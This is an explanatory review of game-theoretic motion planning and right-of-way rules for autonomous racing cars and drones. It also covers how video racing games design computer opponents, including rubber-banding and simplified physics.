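Leader-follower planning, also called Stackelberg planning after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, removes the ambiguity by letting one car commit first. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each path it could take, then picks the path that leaves it best off after that reply. In the miniature-car game, the leader takes the middle path because the follower's best reply is then to stay outside.

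In a race, the car in front is the natural leader. Liniger and Lygeros prove that if the follower has a safe reply to the leader's fastest path, the leader can take that path and the follower can plan around it. The result is both a Stackelberg and a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both cars care about collisions. The program then has to check for collisions between only one of the leader's paths and the follower's options, which took about a thousandth of a second on average. Checking every pair of paths took a third of a second on average and almost two minutes at worst, in a system meant to replan 50 times a second.

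Liniger and Lygeros tested their games only in simulation. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica and colleagues, 2018) applied game theory to drones that do not share their plans but know each other's goals and constraints. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) report in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* that Wang and colleagues later used a faster form of iterated best response on a full-size car, but against a simulated opponent.

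### Where blocking comes from

If a car cares only about its own progress, it has no reason to get in anyone's way. Liniger and Lygeros show what changes when it also wants to stay ahead. In their example, the leader can drive straight on or take a slightly slower curve across the follower's path:

| Leader's path | Leader's progress | Follower's progress after its best reply | Who is ahead at the end |
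|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.88 m | 0.90 m | follower |
| Blocking curve | 0.85 m | 0.81 m | leader |

Blocking reduces the leader's progress by 3 centimetres and the follower's by 9. A leader that maximises only its own progress therefore drives straight on and is overtaken. If the follower's progress, multiplied by a weight μ, is subtracted from the leader's payoff, the payoff is 0.88 − 0.90μ for driving straight on and 0.85 − 0.81μ for blocking, so blocking is better once μ exceeds one third. Liniger and Lygeros instead add a fixed bonus for being ahead, and in their example the leader blocks if the bonus is worth more than 3 centimetres of progress.

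The added term alone does not make the leader block. In a Nash equilibrium, each car chooses its path with the other's path held fixed. The follower's progress is therefore a constant in the leader's calculation, and subtracting a constant cannot change which path is best. If the follower is going to hang back, the leader gains 3 centimetres by driving straight on, and the follower then passes. Even with the added term, the leader loses the place in the example's only Nash equilibrium. In the Stackelberg version, the leader blocks because it accounts for how its own path changes the follower's. It must also be able to commit to the block.

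Li and colleagues, who use iterated best response, produce blocking more directly by rewarding it in the planner's objective. When a car is between 1 and 8 metres ahead of a rival, the reward grows as the car's sideways position near the end of the plan gets closer to the rival's forecast position. In their simulations, cars leave the racing line to block a rival and return when the penalty for the detour becomes too large.

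Defending does not have to involve this much reasoning. Liniger and Lygeros ran 500 simulated races of 40 seconds for each version of their game, with the cars starting at most 20 centimetres apart:

| How the leader treats the follower | Overtakes | Runs in which the car that started ahead finished ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 113 | 384 |
| Avoids collisions | 857 | 292 |
| Avoids collisions, with a bonus for staying ahead | 414 | 329 |

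Ignoring the follower was the best defence because most passes need some cooperation from the car being passed. It also led to more and deeper collisions than the other two versions. The collision probability was around half a percent in all three, so the added danger comes mainly from leaving the follower to do all the avoiding. How acceptable that is depends on who has the right of way.

A defending car can learn to slow its rival as well as hold its line. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) train a policy to place a few target points on the track ahead, and a conventional controller then finds a path near those points that the tyres can manage. The rival has more grip and plans its passes using a one-second preview of the defender's intended path. On five segments of a simulated Thunderhill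 circuit that were not used in training, the policy raised the average time before the rival got past from 8.8 to 14.6 seconds. The defender often slowed before a corner and held the inside, which forced the rival to slow too and kept it from using its extra grip.

On one of the five segments the learned defence did worse, and the rival passed after 6.3 seconds instead of 8.8. The comparison also favours the learned defence, because the baseline is the same controller without the target points and so cannot defend on purpose. Xi and colleagues say it is not meant to represent the strongest possible defence. They leave rules against excessive blocking to future work. Given the bans that Weiss and colleagues mention, some of the policy's moves might not be legal in a real driverless race.

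### Thinking takes time

A plan that accounts for both cars is of little use if the cars have moved on by the time it is ready. Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with racing drones in *Strategizing at Speed*. Two drones race for up to five laps, and whichever leads for longer wins. The trailing drone must avoid contact but may fly 1 m/s faster. The study compares a planner that solves the game with one that has a similar cost function but assumes its opponent will keep its current velocity.

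Papuc and colleagues first paused the simulation whenever a drone was planning, and the game planner won every race. They then kept the simulation running while the drones planned. The game planner still dominated at a top speed of 2 m/s but lost its advantage at 3 m/s. It needed about 60 milliseconds on average, in which a drone at that speed travels only 18 centimetres, but difficult situations sometimes took more than two seconds. In two seconds the drone travels 6 metres, and the rules disqualify a drone that strays more than 2 metres from the track. The game planner lost because it sometimes took too long to plan, but its plans were still safer, and the simpler planner caused more collisions.

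Their remedy is to do most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network for each player to output a strategy close to the equilibrium. The two networks learn at the same time, and training includes random delays and takes about three hours. The trained network needs 3.5 milliseconds per plan. At the higher speed, it beat the original game planner and two predict-then-plan methods, whether or not the clock was paused. Real flights showed the same pattern, but each comparison had only eight races, flown in a room 8 metres by 5. Cameras in the room measured the drones' positions and a laptop computed the plans, so the flights did not test whether a drone can find its rival with its own sensors.

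Li and colleagues reduce planning time by simulating their candidates in parallel on a graphics processor. A complete plan takes 0.095 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds for iterated best response with a conventional optimiser. In simulated 11-second runs with up to ten cars, planning time stayed low and there were no collisions. But 0.095 seconds is still long for a full-size car, which covers nearly 7 metres in that time at 70 m/s.

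Zhang and Tsiotras instead solve for all the cars' paths at once, and have tested this with real cars on their BuzzRacer platform. *Residual Descent Differential Dynamic Game (RD3G)* (2024), which describes an earlier solver, gives the cars' scale as 1/28, their top speed as 3.5 m/s and the track size as 3 by 5 metres. In an experiment with that solver, one car running it overtook another running ordinary predictive control. Zhang and Tsiotras now report six cars under the new solver's control, and show a three-car overtake. A plan takes 120 milliseconds on average, during which a car at top speed travels 42 centimetres, or nearly 12 metres at full scale. In *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026), a related solver with similar planning times ran four BuzzRacer cars, which weaved, overtook and raced side by side without colliding.

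| Work | What ran | Opponent | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | simulated full-size cars | stays on the racing line | 49 ms |
| Jardali and colleagues | simulation, then one real small car | virtual in the hardware test | under 20 ms |
| Li and colleagues | simulated small cars, up to ten | usually the same planner, 10% slower | 95 ms |
| Xi and colleagues | simulated full-size cars | tries to pass, with more grip | 33 ms |
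| Papuc and colleagues | simulation, then two real drones | other planners | 3.5 ms (learned version) |
| Zhang and Tsiotras | real cars at 1/28 scale, up to six | the same planner | 120 ms |

TUM's predict-then-plan software has overtaken real full-size rivals. None of the game-theoretic planners in the table has done so.

### Which equilibrium, and whose aims?

Faster computers will shorten planning time but will not settle which equilibrium two cars should play. Liniger and Lygeros add a rule, agreed before the race, that when there are several equilibria the cars play the one that is best for the car in front.

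The solution a program finds often depends on its initial guess. Zhang and Tsiotras warn against using the previous plan as that guess, as single-car planners usually do, because the program may keep planning a path through a closing gap between two cars when it should go round them. The two researchers instead run two searches in parallel, one starting from no steering or acceleration and the other from a simulated drive that ignores the other cars.

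Some solutions that solvers find are not equilibria. Many solvers look for a point where small changes to a car's path no longer affect its score, but the paths on either side of that point may score better. This can happen when a car is lined up exactly behind its rival and would do better by moving either left or right. Zhang and Tsiotras change the calculation to steer the search away from many of these points, then check whether each car's path is the best of those near it. In simulated highway merges with two to eight cars, this raised the share of solutions that were genuine equilibria, although a few more searches failed to finish. The shares of searches that finished and of solutions that were genuine both fell as cars were added.

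All of this assumes that the rival's objective is known. Zhang and Tsiotras consider only games in which every player's objective is common knowledge. In the four-car BuzzRacer experiment, the planner computes the paths and sends each to that car's controller, so each rival roughly follows the plan. In the drone races, a referee program announces which drone is attacking, and that determines its speed limit and its duty to avoid contact. These are fair tests of a solver, but they leave out the problem TUM had in Abu Dhabi. A game-theoretic planner that modelled the rival as trying to go as fast as possible would probably also have predicted that it would brake at the normal point.

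Li and colleagues come closest to testing this, by adding random errors to the forecasts of the rivals' paths. With the larger errors, the average spell of close racing was 64% shorter, but 94% of the ego car's wins were still free of collisions, against 96% without errors. The planner kept its distance when forecasts were bad, as it should. But random errors around the right path are milder than misjudging what the rival intends, which can shift the whole forecast in one direction. Li and colleagues plan to have the planner recognize opponents' driving styles.

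### Does it beat a good forecast?

The clearest evidence for game-theoretic planning is the drone experiment with the clock paused, because computing time didn't affect the result. But the losing planner predicted that its rival would fly straight at constant speed, which is a poor forecast on a track full of bends. Papuc and colleagues also tested a planner with a better forecast, that the rival would fly the best path it would choose if it were alone. Their learned planner beat this one too, including on tracks it had not trained on. But it also beat the game-theoretic planner it was meant to imitate, even with the clock paused. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than anticipating reactions, perhaps because training finds better solutions than the solver does.

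The results for Li and colleagues' planner are harder to interpret because a planner can win a race in which it crashes. A crash by the planner's car ends the run, and the planner wins if it has made more progress than either opponent by then. In 42 simulated races against two slower opponents, Li and colleagues' planner won 40, all without a collision. A conventional predictive controller won 39, but only one without a collision. Putting that controller inside an iterated best response loop, so that it reasoned about the opponents' reactions, made almost no difference to its results. It won 36 races, two of them without a collision, and took twice as long to plan.

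Removing the game-related terms from Li and colleagues' own cost function cut the planner's wins to 21, three of them clean. That drop can't be credited to strategic reasoning alone, because the removed terms include the penalty for getting too close to other cars. Removing the strict collision and track-edge check left no clean wins, so much of the planner's success seems to come from ordinary safety checks.

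If the rival holds its line, as the rules may require, a planner needs only a good forecast of the rival's path. Weiss and colleagues' planner had no model of reactions, and 87% of its passes succeeded. If the rival does react, no single forecast can be right for every move the ego car might make. A planner could instead predict a separate response to each path it is considering. It could learn these responses from how rivals have driven, without assuming that they play an equilibrium. Weiss and colleagues propose a similar method as future work, which would predict both cars' paths jointly. A fair test would give the response-predicting planner, a game-theoretic one and a fixed-forecast one the same computing time, and race them against drivers whose aims were not given to any of the planners.

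## Who has to give way, and how does software apply the rule?

A car has less need to guess a rival's aims when both follow the same rule about who gives way. Suppose two evenly matched cars reach a corner together, and each can hold its line or yield. The payoffs below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern of a small gain for winning the corner and a large loss for crashing.

| | Rival holds | Rival yields |
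|---|---|---|
| **Ego car holds** | crash: both −10 | ego car +1, rival −1 |
| **Ego car yields** | ego car −1, rival +1 | both 0 |

As in Liniger and Lygeros's game, two equilibria each favour one car, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. In a third, each car chooses at random. If the rival holds with probability p, the ego car earns (1 − p) − 10p on average by holding and −p by yielding. These are equal at p = 0.1, so both cars hold and crash in 1% of contests. Over 50 independent contests, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

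A larger penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer, but it also leaves little racing. If the penalty is C, each car holds with probability 1/C, so raising C from 10 to 100 cuts the crash rate from one contest in 100 to one in 10,000. At the higher penalty, both cars yield about 98% of the time.

A shared rule, such as "the car on the inside holds", selects one outcome and removes the risk, provided both cars agree on whom it favours. The car that must yield gets −1, but it would get −10 by holding, so it has no reason to break the rule. If the cars disagree in 2% of contests, and in half of those each believes it has priority, the crash rate is back to 1%.

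### What human drivers owe each other

Formula 1 stewards judge incidents using the *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) of the FIA, motorsport's world governing body. The guidelines give an overtaking car a right to room if it is far enough alongside. A car overtaking on the inside of a corner must have its front axle at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex. A car overtaking on the outside must have its front axle ahead of the other car's at the apex. In both cases, the driver must have the car under control and be able to finish the corner within the track limits. If the overtaking car meets these conditions, the defender has to avoid hitting it or forcing it off the track.

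These thresholds depend on which car is overtaking as well as where the cars are. Suppose that at the apex the inside car's front axle is between the outside car's mirror and front axle. If the inside car is overtaking, it has earned room. If the outside car is overtaking, the outside car has earned room, because its front axle is ahead of the inside car's. A program could not tell these cases apart from the cars' positions alone, so it would also have to record which car was in front before the corner.

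The thresholds have also changed. An earlier version, quoted in PlanetF1's *F1 overtaking rules*, required a "significant portion" of the overtaking car to be alongside. The FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2024), from its Drivers Commission, required a car on the outside to be at least level, front axle to front axle. The Formula 1 version in the FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2025) required it to be ahead, as the current one does. This is a small adjustment for human drivers, but it could cause a conflict between cars programmed by different teams. If the outside car followed the 2024 rule, the inside car followed the 2025 rule, and they reached the apex exactly level, the outside car would be entitled to room under its rule, but the inside car would have no duty to leave it under its own.

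Other rules limit what the defender can do before the corner. A driver may change direction only once to defend a position, and should leave at least a car's width at the edge of the track when moving back towards the racing line. Once braking has begun, the defender may not change direction except to follow the racing line. A chaser braking near the grip limit could not steer round a car that moved across then.

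Lapping is simpler because overlap doesn't matter. A driver about to be lapped must let the faster car past, normally on the next straight at the latest.

### Roles, lanes and flags

The Indy Autonomous Challenge avoided most of these questions in its first passing competition, at Las Vegas in January 2022. Under the rules in its *Autonomous Challenge @ CES*, officials in race control signal each car to act as attacker or defender. The defender must stay on the inner half of the track and keep within 5% of a set speed. The attacker must stay at least 30 metres behind while their lines cross, and at least 2 metres to the side when passing. At 130 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about half a second.

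The attacker may pass only after race control sends a waving green flag, and at lower speeds it may pass only within a marked zone. To complete the pass, it has to pull 30 metres ahead and cross the centreline into the inner lane. The cars then swap roles, and the defender's speed goes up once each car has completed a pass.

In terms of the game above, the defender has no choice to make. This makes the contest safer, but it tests the attacker's ability to pass a cooperative car more than its ability to race. The organisers loosened the format in the second season. Saba, Adetunji and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* that the defender then had more freedom to choose its line, which made passing harder.

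A lane rule can also lead teams to design software in ways that don't suit racing without lanes. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes the Italian team Unimore's system, discusses moving to the outer lane as soon as the car becomes the attacker, which would keep the cars apart most of the time. The team instead kept the attacker on its usual racing line until it was close to the defender, partly because the outer lane was longer and often dirtier, and partly because the team wanted software that could race without lanes.

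In July 2026, the Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026) announced that it would hold its passing competition on a road course, Laguna Seca, that September. All six earlier competitions had been on ovals, which turn only one way, so the inner lane is always on the same side. On a road course the inside switches between left and right, so a defender told to keep to the inside would have to cross the attacker's path between corners.

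The series' earlier simulation race had no fixed lanes. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that an overtaking car was fully responsible for not hitting a car on its racing line or forcing it off that line. Officials removed an overtaker that caused a collision. The car described in the paper was programmed to avoid every collision, including those that the rules made the other car's responsibility. In the team's own tests, six cars running the same program drove 30 laps without touching. In the race, the team's car swerved to avoid a rival that had come too close, spun off the track and finished sixth, which shows that giving way more than the rules require isn't always safer at the limit of grip.

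Flags need precise meanings too. In Formula 1, a driver who sees a single waved yellow flag must slow down and be ready to change direction. According to the FIA, one way to show that they slowed down is to take at least 5% longer through that part of the track than on previous laps, or 15% longer under double yellows. Drivers can work out a suitable speed from what they see ahead. The Las Vegas rules instead gave the cars a range of 60 to 80 mph.

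Josh Roles, the Abu Dhabi league's head of racing operations, makes the same distinction in an interview published by A2RL (2025). He says a human acts on a yellow flag, but a driverless car receives a signal and has to be "pre-programmed to react in a particular way". The Munich team's software turns each flag into settings such as a maximum speed, a following distance and whether overtaking is allowed. If those settings don't fit the situation, the car can run as programmed and still do the wrong thing, as happened under a yellow flag in the league's 2024 final.

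### Writing right of way into a planner

In A2RL's multi-car races, the cars have to work out for themselves who has the right of way. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the rule that TUM programmed for 2024:

1. The car in front may follow its racing line until the car behind starts an overtake.
2. An overtake starts when the car behind crosses two set thresholds, one for its distance along the track from the leader and one for its offset to the side.
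3. The leader must then leave enough space, provided that the space was there when the attempt started. It does not have to open a gap for the attacker.

To decide when to react to a chasing car, the software draws a virtual cone behind its own car, with dimensions based on those thresholds. It ignores a rival inside the cone and reacts only to one that is both close and far enough to the side to be attempting a pass. The planner favors paths that keep away from other cars, so without the cone, any rival could make the leader leave its line by driving up close behind.

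The cone bends with the track. On a curve with a radius of 100 metres, a car following 20 metres behind on exactly the same line is about 2 metres to one side of a straight line drawn back from the leader. If the cone were straight, the software could mistake that offset for an attack.

TUM also uses the rule in its forecasts, so its software predicts that a leader being overtaken will keep its distance from the track edge. The racing line often crosses the track, so a forecast based on it alone would show the leader closing the gap.

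Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*. Their simplified rule gives the attacker the right of way when it is less than two car lengths behind the defender and at least half a car width to one side. The defender must then leave 1.5 car widths on that side, or whatever was available at the time if that was less. The attacker remains responsible for avoiding a collision. If the cars are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, the attacker has the right of way when its centre is less than 10 metres behind the defender's and at least 1 metre to one side. The defender must then leave 3 metres between its own centre and the outermost position the attacker's centre can take.

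To apply this rule, the program must keep a record of both cars' positions, which it updates while the attacker is more than two car lengths back. When the attacker gets closer than that, the program stops updating the record and uses it to decide who has the right of way, on which side, and how much room the defender must leave. If the attacker drops back, the program resumes the updates.

Turning the rule into formulas seems to have changed it slightly. The written rule appears to cover a car that closes up directly behind the defender and then pulls out. Under the formulas, that car gets no right of way until it has dropped back and approached again, because the program checks the sideways offset only in the frozen record. Either version could be a reasonable racing rule, but two teams that programmed different versions would disagree about one of the most common ways to start a pass.

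Prignoli and colleagues compared two attackers in 100 simulated attempts on the Modena circuit, against a slower defender that always obeyed the rule. The attacker that took the rule into account completed 96% of its passes. The other assumed the defender would follow its racing line and completed 29%, because it often predicted that the defender would move across and abandoned the pass. Most of the difference therefore came from whether the attacker predicted that the gap would stay open. The test favours the rule, however, because the defender received the attacker's whole planned path and the two cars always agreed on which had priority.

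### When the cars disagree

The software in a real car has to use imperfect measurements to judge whether a threshold has been met. Saba and colleagues report that differences in speed can blur camera images, and that a passing car can throw up enough dust to interfere with laser scanners. The rear wing on the A2RL car blocks part of the laser scanners' view, and TUM partly compensates with radar. Human drivers also have blind spots. VSCDA's *Racing Room & Passing Guidelines* (2014), written for club racing, warn that a driver overtaking on the outside cannot expect room from a leader who has had no chance to see the overtaking car.

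Small errors in measuring the gap can make the two cars disagree about when the attacker crossed the threshold. Suppose the attacker is gaining on the defender at 5 m/s, and each car's estimate of the gap may be wrong by up to half a metre. One car may then register the crossing up to 0.2 seconds before the other. At 70 m/s, both travel 14 metres in that time. If the defender is also moving across the track at 3 m/s, their measurements of the available room can differ by 0.6 metres, so the attacker may calculate that it is due 3 metres while the defender calculates 2.4. The disagreement can last longer when the cars are more evenly matched. If the attacker is gaining at only 1 m/s, it can last a full second, or 70 metres.

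A referee could decide which car must give way, as in the drone races run by Papuc and colleagues, where the roles switch when the attacker gets 0.75 metres ahead. This works well in a small room with accurate tracking. On a full-size circuit, the referee would need equally precise positions and a link fast enough for every corner. The Las Vegas cars received each other's positions through a timing system, but according to the rules, those positions might be coarse. The system was meant for finding a rival beyond sensor range, not for judging whether cars overlapped.

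Teams could also make their cars cautious near the threshold, so that an attacker claims room only when it is clearly past it and a defender starts to leave room slightly before it. Most disagreements would then end with both cars yielding, which carries no penalty in the game above, instead of both holding. But rivals can exploit a car that gives way too readily. Prignoli and colleagues leave collision avoidance out of the defender's planning because an attacker could otherwise use the defender's caution to force it off the racing line.

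### Exact thresholds or judgement?

The case for exact rules is that a driverless car has to decide before any contact, usually within a fraction of a second, and cannot ask a steward what counts as a reasonable line. Exact rules also let teams test compliance in simulation and let rivals predict what the car will do. Prignoli and colleagues' attacker gained its advantage from such predictions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety takes the same approach to road traffic.

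However, exact rules can reward drivers for meeting the threshold instead of driving safely. A driver who needs to be alongside at the apex can get there by braking too late to make the corner. The FIA therefore tells stewards to consider whether either driver came off the brakes to gain priority, how the cars got into the situation, what the drivers could reasonably have seen or anticipated, and whether anyone tried to avoid the collision. Limits on defending raise similar problems. *ARGOS* (2024), a system for two-car races, caps how many times a defender may block during an overtake, because otherwise the leader would always stay in front. But the program then needs a definition of a block, and a slow drift across the track might not meet it.

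The FIA deliberately keeps its guidelines flexible, and published them as having no regulatory value (FIA, 2026). Stewards can excuse a driver who crossed a threshold while trying to avoid an accident. This flexibility means that drivers cannot be certain of a decision in advance, and an engineer has to guess how officials will weigh each factor.

Some of the stewards' questions are easier to answer for a driverless car, because its logs can show whether the sensors had detected the other car, what the software predicted and when it applied the brakes. The stewards still have to judge whether that prediction was reasonable.

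Cars and stewards can use different kinds of rules because cars have to act before a collision and stewards assess it afterwards. The Indy Autonomous Challenge gave its cars exact distances and left penalties to the race director. If a crash disabled one car before the championship round, the other advanced unless the director found that car at fault. Without that exception, a team could have won a match by disabling its rival's car.

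This split seems the best arrangement for now, provided that every team programs the same thresholds and that penalties are consistent enough to plan around. Organisers can look for gaps in the rules before a race. A2RL uses its simulated series partly to stress-test its sporting rules, according to RACER's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League pushing AI tech to the limits* (2025). Instead of programming thresholds, engineers can also train the software with penalties for contact, as Sony did with GT Sophy, but rivals then have no written rule to help them predict what it will do.

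## Why do opponents in racing games cheat or crash?

Game studios were putting computer-driven cars into traffic long before A2RL, but not with the aim of winning. Dill (2013) argues in *What is Game AI?* that every technique in game AI should serve to create "a compelling experience for the player". An opponent that pulls out of sight in the first minute doesn't provide that, however well it drives. Much of what players call cheating comes from trying to create that experience, while most crashes happen because opponents follow a path prepared for an empty track.

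### A stored line and a few behaviours

*An Architecture Overview for AI in Racing Games*, Tomlinson and Melder's chapter in the 2013 handbook *Game AI Pro*, describes a typical design. A designer places a racing line on the track by hand, as a curve through a chain of points, and an automatic search then improves it. Moving a single point half a metre sideways only puts a kink in the line, so Tomlinson and Melder recommend moving several neighbouring points together. They also recommend joining stretches of two good lines. The search keeps any change that lowers the lap time. The radius of each bend and the available grip then determine the target speed for that bend.

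A controller steers the car along the line. A common type is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which adds up three corrections:

steering = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

Here e is the car's sideways distance from the line, and the three K values are constants the programmer tunes. The first term steers harder the further the car is from the line. The second grows as long as the car stays on one side, which corrects for a steady push such as a sloping road. The third reduces the steering as the car returns, so that it doesn't overshoot. With made-up values of 2 degrees per metre for K_p and 1 degree per metre per second for K_d, a car 1.5 metres off the line and returning at 1 m/s gets 3 degrees from the first term and −1 from the third. None of the terms depends on other cars, so any response to traffic has to come from elsewhere in the program.

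To make some drivers faster than others, the program multiplies the grip it assumes by a skill factor. Tomlinson and Melder suggest a range as narrow as 98–99%, because small differences add up. If grip limits a car all the way round a 90-second lap, 1% less grip adds about 0.45 seconds. After ten laps the car is 4.5 seconds behind, or 225 metres at 50 m/s. They also suggest letting each driver's skill rise and fall, for example over a 100-second cycle, so that a driver who is fast on average is sometimes easy to pass.

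Scripted behaviours control how a car responds to the others. The program scores each behaviour and switches when another scores clearly higher than the current one. Normal driving might always score 500 out of 1,000. Overtaking scores higher when there is a slower car within range and a wide enough gap beside it. If the gap closes, the car stops trying to overtake and waits a few seconds before it can try again. A blocking car makes small steering moves to match the line of the car behind.

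Tomlinson and Melder suggest that a car should stop blocking when it endangers the other driver, and that the endangered car could send the blocker a complaint. This simple right-of-way rule is easier to apply in a game than on the real tracks at Yas Marina or Las Vegas, because in a game a single program has every car's exact position.

### Rubber-banding

Players call at least three practices "cheating". A game may change the opponents' performance to keep them near the player (rubber-banding), give them simpler physics or more grip than the player has, or let them use information the player cannot get.

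A basic rubber-banding rule takes four steps:

1. Measure the gap g, in metres, from the player to the opponent along the track. It is positive if the opponent is ahead.
2. If g is above 100, treat it as 100. If it is below −100, treat it as −100.
3. Multiply the opponent's normal speed by 1 − 0.05 × g/100.
4. Repeat at every update.

These numbers and those in the following example are invented. The opponent's normal speed is 50 m/s. When it is 60 metres ahead, the multiplier is 0.97, so it slows to 48.5 m/s. When it is 60 metres behind, it speeds up to 51.5 m/s.

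If the player averages 51 m/s, they would be 600 metres ahead after ten minutes without rubber-banding. With it, the lead stops growing at 40 metres, because the opponent's speed has then also risen to 51 m/s. If the player loses 50 metres through a mistake with four minutes to go, they regain almost all of it under the rule and still win by about 40 metres. If they make the same mistake five seconds from the finish, they lose by about 4 metres.

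*The Pure Advantage* (2009), by Jimenez, a developer at Disney's Black Rock studio, describes the opponents in the off-road racing game *Pure*. Jimenez's main objection to rubber-banding is that the end of the race decides the result, however well the player drives for the first three-quarters. The speed changes are also easy to spot, with opponents going "superhumanly fast or brain dead slow".

Rubber-banding can change an opponent's speed indirectly. Tomlinson and Melder prefer to adjust the opponent's tyre grip or engine power, because a driver program that pushes past the grip limit slides and loses time. According to Dexerto, older Forza games added weight to opponents that got too far ahead and altered their aerodynamics to slow them down. Tomlinson and Melder explain that the usual plan is for opponents to beat the player early on and lose at the end, ideally with the player taking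 the lead in the last few hundred metres.

### The race script in *Pure*

Black Rock wanted to be fair, so it first gave the riders fixed skill levels. On normal difficulty, these ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The races were nearly always too hard or too easy for a given player, who then spent much of the race alone. The studio next adjusted the riders' skills according to their race positions. Jimenez concedes that this was arguably rubber-banding, and that the team used another name because the term had a bad reputation.

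The final version gave each computer rider a moving target point, which the game measured from the player's position:

| Group | Riders | Target at the start | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 4 | 500 m ahead of the player | level with the player |
| Middle | 4 | 250 m ahead | 250 m behind |
| Back | 4 | level | 500 m behind |
| Close | 3 | level | level |

A rider's skill rises or falls in proportion to its distance from the target, up to a cap at 150 metres. Early in the race, an advanced rider 400 metres ahead of the player still speeds up, because the target is 500 metres ahead. Over the race, the player catches the middle group, passes it and reaches the leaders near the finish. The difficulty setting limits how far any rider's skill can change, so a very good player can still pull away and a very bad one still finishes behind.

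Jimenez's team also kept the riders from speeding up to exploit a player's mistake late in the race. The largest allowed increase in the riders' skill shrinks to zero over the last fifth of the race, but they can still slow down if the player falls behind.

*Pure*'s lead gameplay programmer, Iain Gilfeather, called rubber-banding "not fair" and "not fun" in GamesIndustry.biz's *Rubber banding is "not fair and not fun"*. But *Pure* also changed its riders' performance according to where the player was, which is rubber-banding in the ordinary sense, though with a better-designed target and tighter limits. Gilfeather's explanation in the trade magazine MCV is partly about appearances. If players see the opponents adjusting to them, he says, "they'll feel like they're only along for the ride". Jimenez likewise hopes players never noticed the system.

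### Different physics and private information

The simplest opponents have no physics. They slide along the stored line at speeds set by a formula, and the program checks only whether something blocks the line within braking distance. Other games simulate the opponents' cars with what Tomlinson and Melder call a "cut-down" version of the player's physics. The two versions may give different results even with identical settings, so the studio has to adjust the opponents' grip or power to compensate.

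A player can notice even a small difference in grip. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the player's tyres can supply 15 m/s² of lateral acceleration and the opponent's 10% more. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the player can do 38.7 m/s and the opponent 40.6 m/s. A player who tries to follow the opponent through at the same speed will slide off.

Racing games give opponents simpler physics mainly to save computing time. Esaki (2023), in *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*, describes a tyre model with eight points of contact updated 360 times a second, compared with one point updated 60 times a second in the previous games. For all four tyres on 20 cars, the new model would take 230,400 contact calculations a second, compared with 4,800 for the old one. The Canberra Times calls the choice between full and reduced physics for opponents the racing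 game developer's dilemma.

Players often struggle to find out which choice a studio made. In *Are AI vehicles subject to player vehicle physics?* (Unster, 2025), a thread on the forum for the simulator *Automobilista 2*, one player asks the title question and another answers that the opponents don't follow the player's physics. This is weak evidence because it is only a player's recollection.

An opponent can also have the same car and controls as the player but better information. *Computer-Controlled Cars in Vamos* (Varner, 2012) describes an open-source racing game whose computer drivers can use only the throttle, brakes, steering, clutch and gears. They still have detailed data about the track and the state of their car, and can operate the controls more precisely than a person. A human has to judge from sound, sight and the feel of the wheel whether a tyre is about to slide, while the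 program can read this from the car's data.

Tomlinson and Melder see no harm in letting one computer driver check whether another is about to turn left, since an experienced racer can often tell. They suggest making the answers a little unreliable. In effect, the opponents have an honest radio link, which rival driverless cars lack. The program cannot check what a human player intends, so these opponents should be better at avoiding each other than at avoiding the player.

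### Where the contact comes from

Much of the contact happens because opponents steer back towards their stored line. Suppose the player is on that line and an opponent is alongside, with its centre 3 metres to the left of the player's. If both cars are 2 metres wide, the gap between them is 1 metre. Unless another part of the program changes the controller's target, the controller treats the 3 metres as an error and steers right. At a sideways speed of 2 m/s, the cars touch in half a second.

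The car can steer harder towards the player the longer it is held off its target line. With the invented K_p from earlier, 3 metres of error produces 6 degrees of steering. If K_i is 0.5 degrees per metre per second and the car is held 3 metres off the line for four seconds, the second term adds another 6 degrees, which doubles the steering towards the player. Programmers can prevent this by limiting the second term or by moving the target line while another car is alongside.

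The stored speeds also cause problems because they are correct only on the stored line. Suppose an opponent with 20 m/s² of grip moves to the 80-metre inside path from the earlier cornering example but keeps the 45 m/s stored for the 100-metre line. Holding the inside path at that speed takes 25 m/s², so the car drifts back out towards the stored line, where the player may be.

Many hits from behind happen because the opponent detects the car ahead too late. For example, an opponent that responds only to cars within 20 metres might approach at 60 m/s while the player has slowed to 40 m/s for a corner. If the opponent brakes at 10 m/s², it needs the whole 20-metre gap to slow to the player's speed. Tomlinson and Melder give ten updates a second as an example rate for the layer that chooses behaviours. If the opponent starts braking one update late, it hits the player at about 6 m/s.

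Many opponents also don't predict what the player will do. Before a corner, a player on the racing line keeps to the outside edge, which leaves a wide gap on the inside. A program that doesn't predict the turn starts an overtake, and its car reaches the gap just as the player turns in. A different mistake had a similar result for TUM's driverless car, which wrongly predicted that its rival would brake at the usual point.

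Tomlinson and Melder's overtaking behaviour deliberately increases the risk. The car drives closer to its limit, leaves less room and may brake late enough to slide a little, and in some games light contact is acceptable. Their design also includes a "race choreographer", a script that can blow a tyre, change a driver's skill halfway through the race, or make an opponent try to hit the player, who can't tell a scripted collision from a mistake.

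Better planning would prevent many accidental crashes, but games have little time for it. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for all the work on each frame, including the graphics. If it spent 2 milliseconds on decisions for 20 opponents (an invented figure), each opponent would get 0.1 milliseconds. The overtaking planner by Weiss and colleagues took 49 milliseconds per plan, about 490 times as long. Games can spread slower decisions over several frames, but that only narrows the gap.

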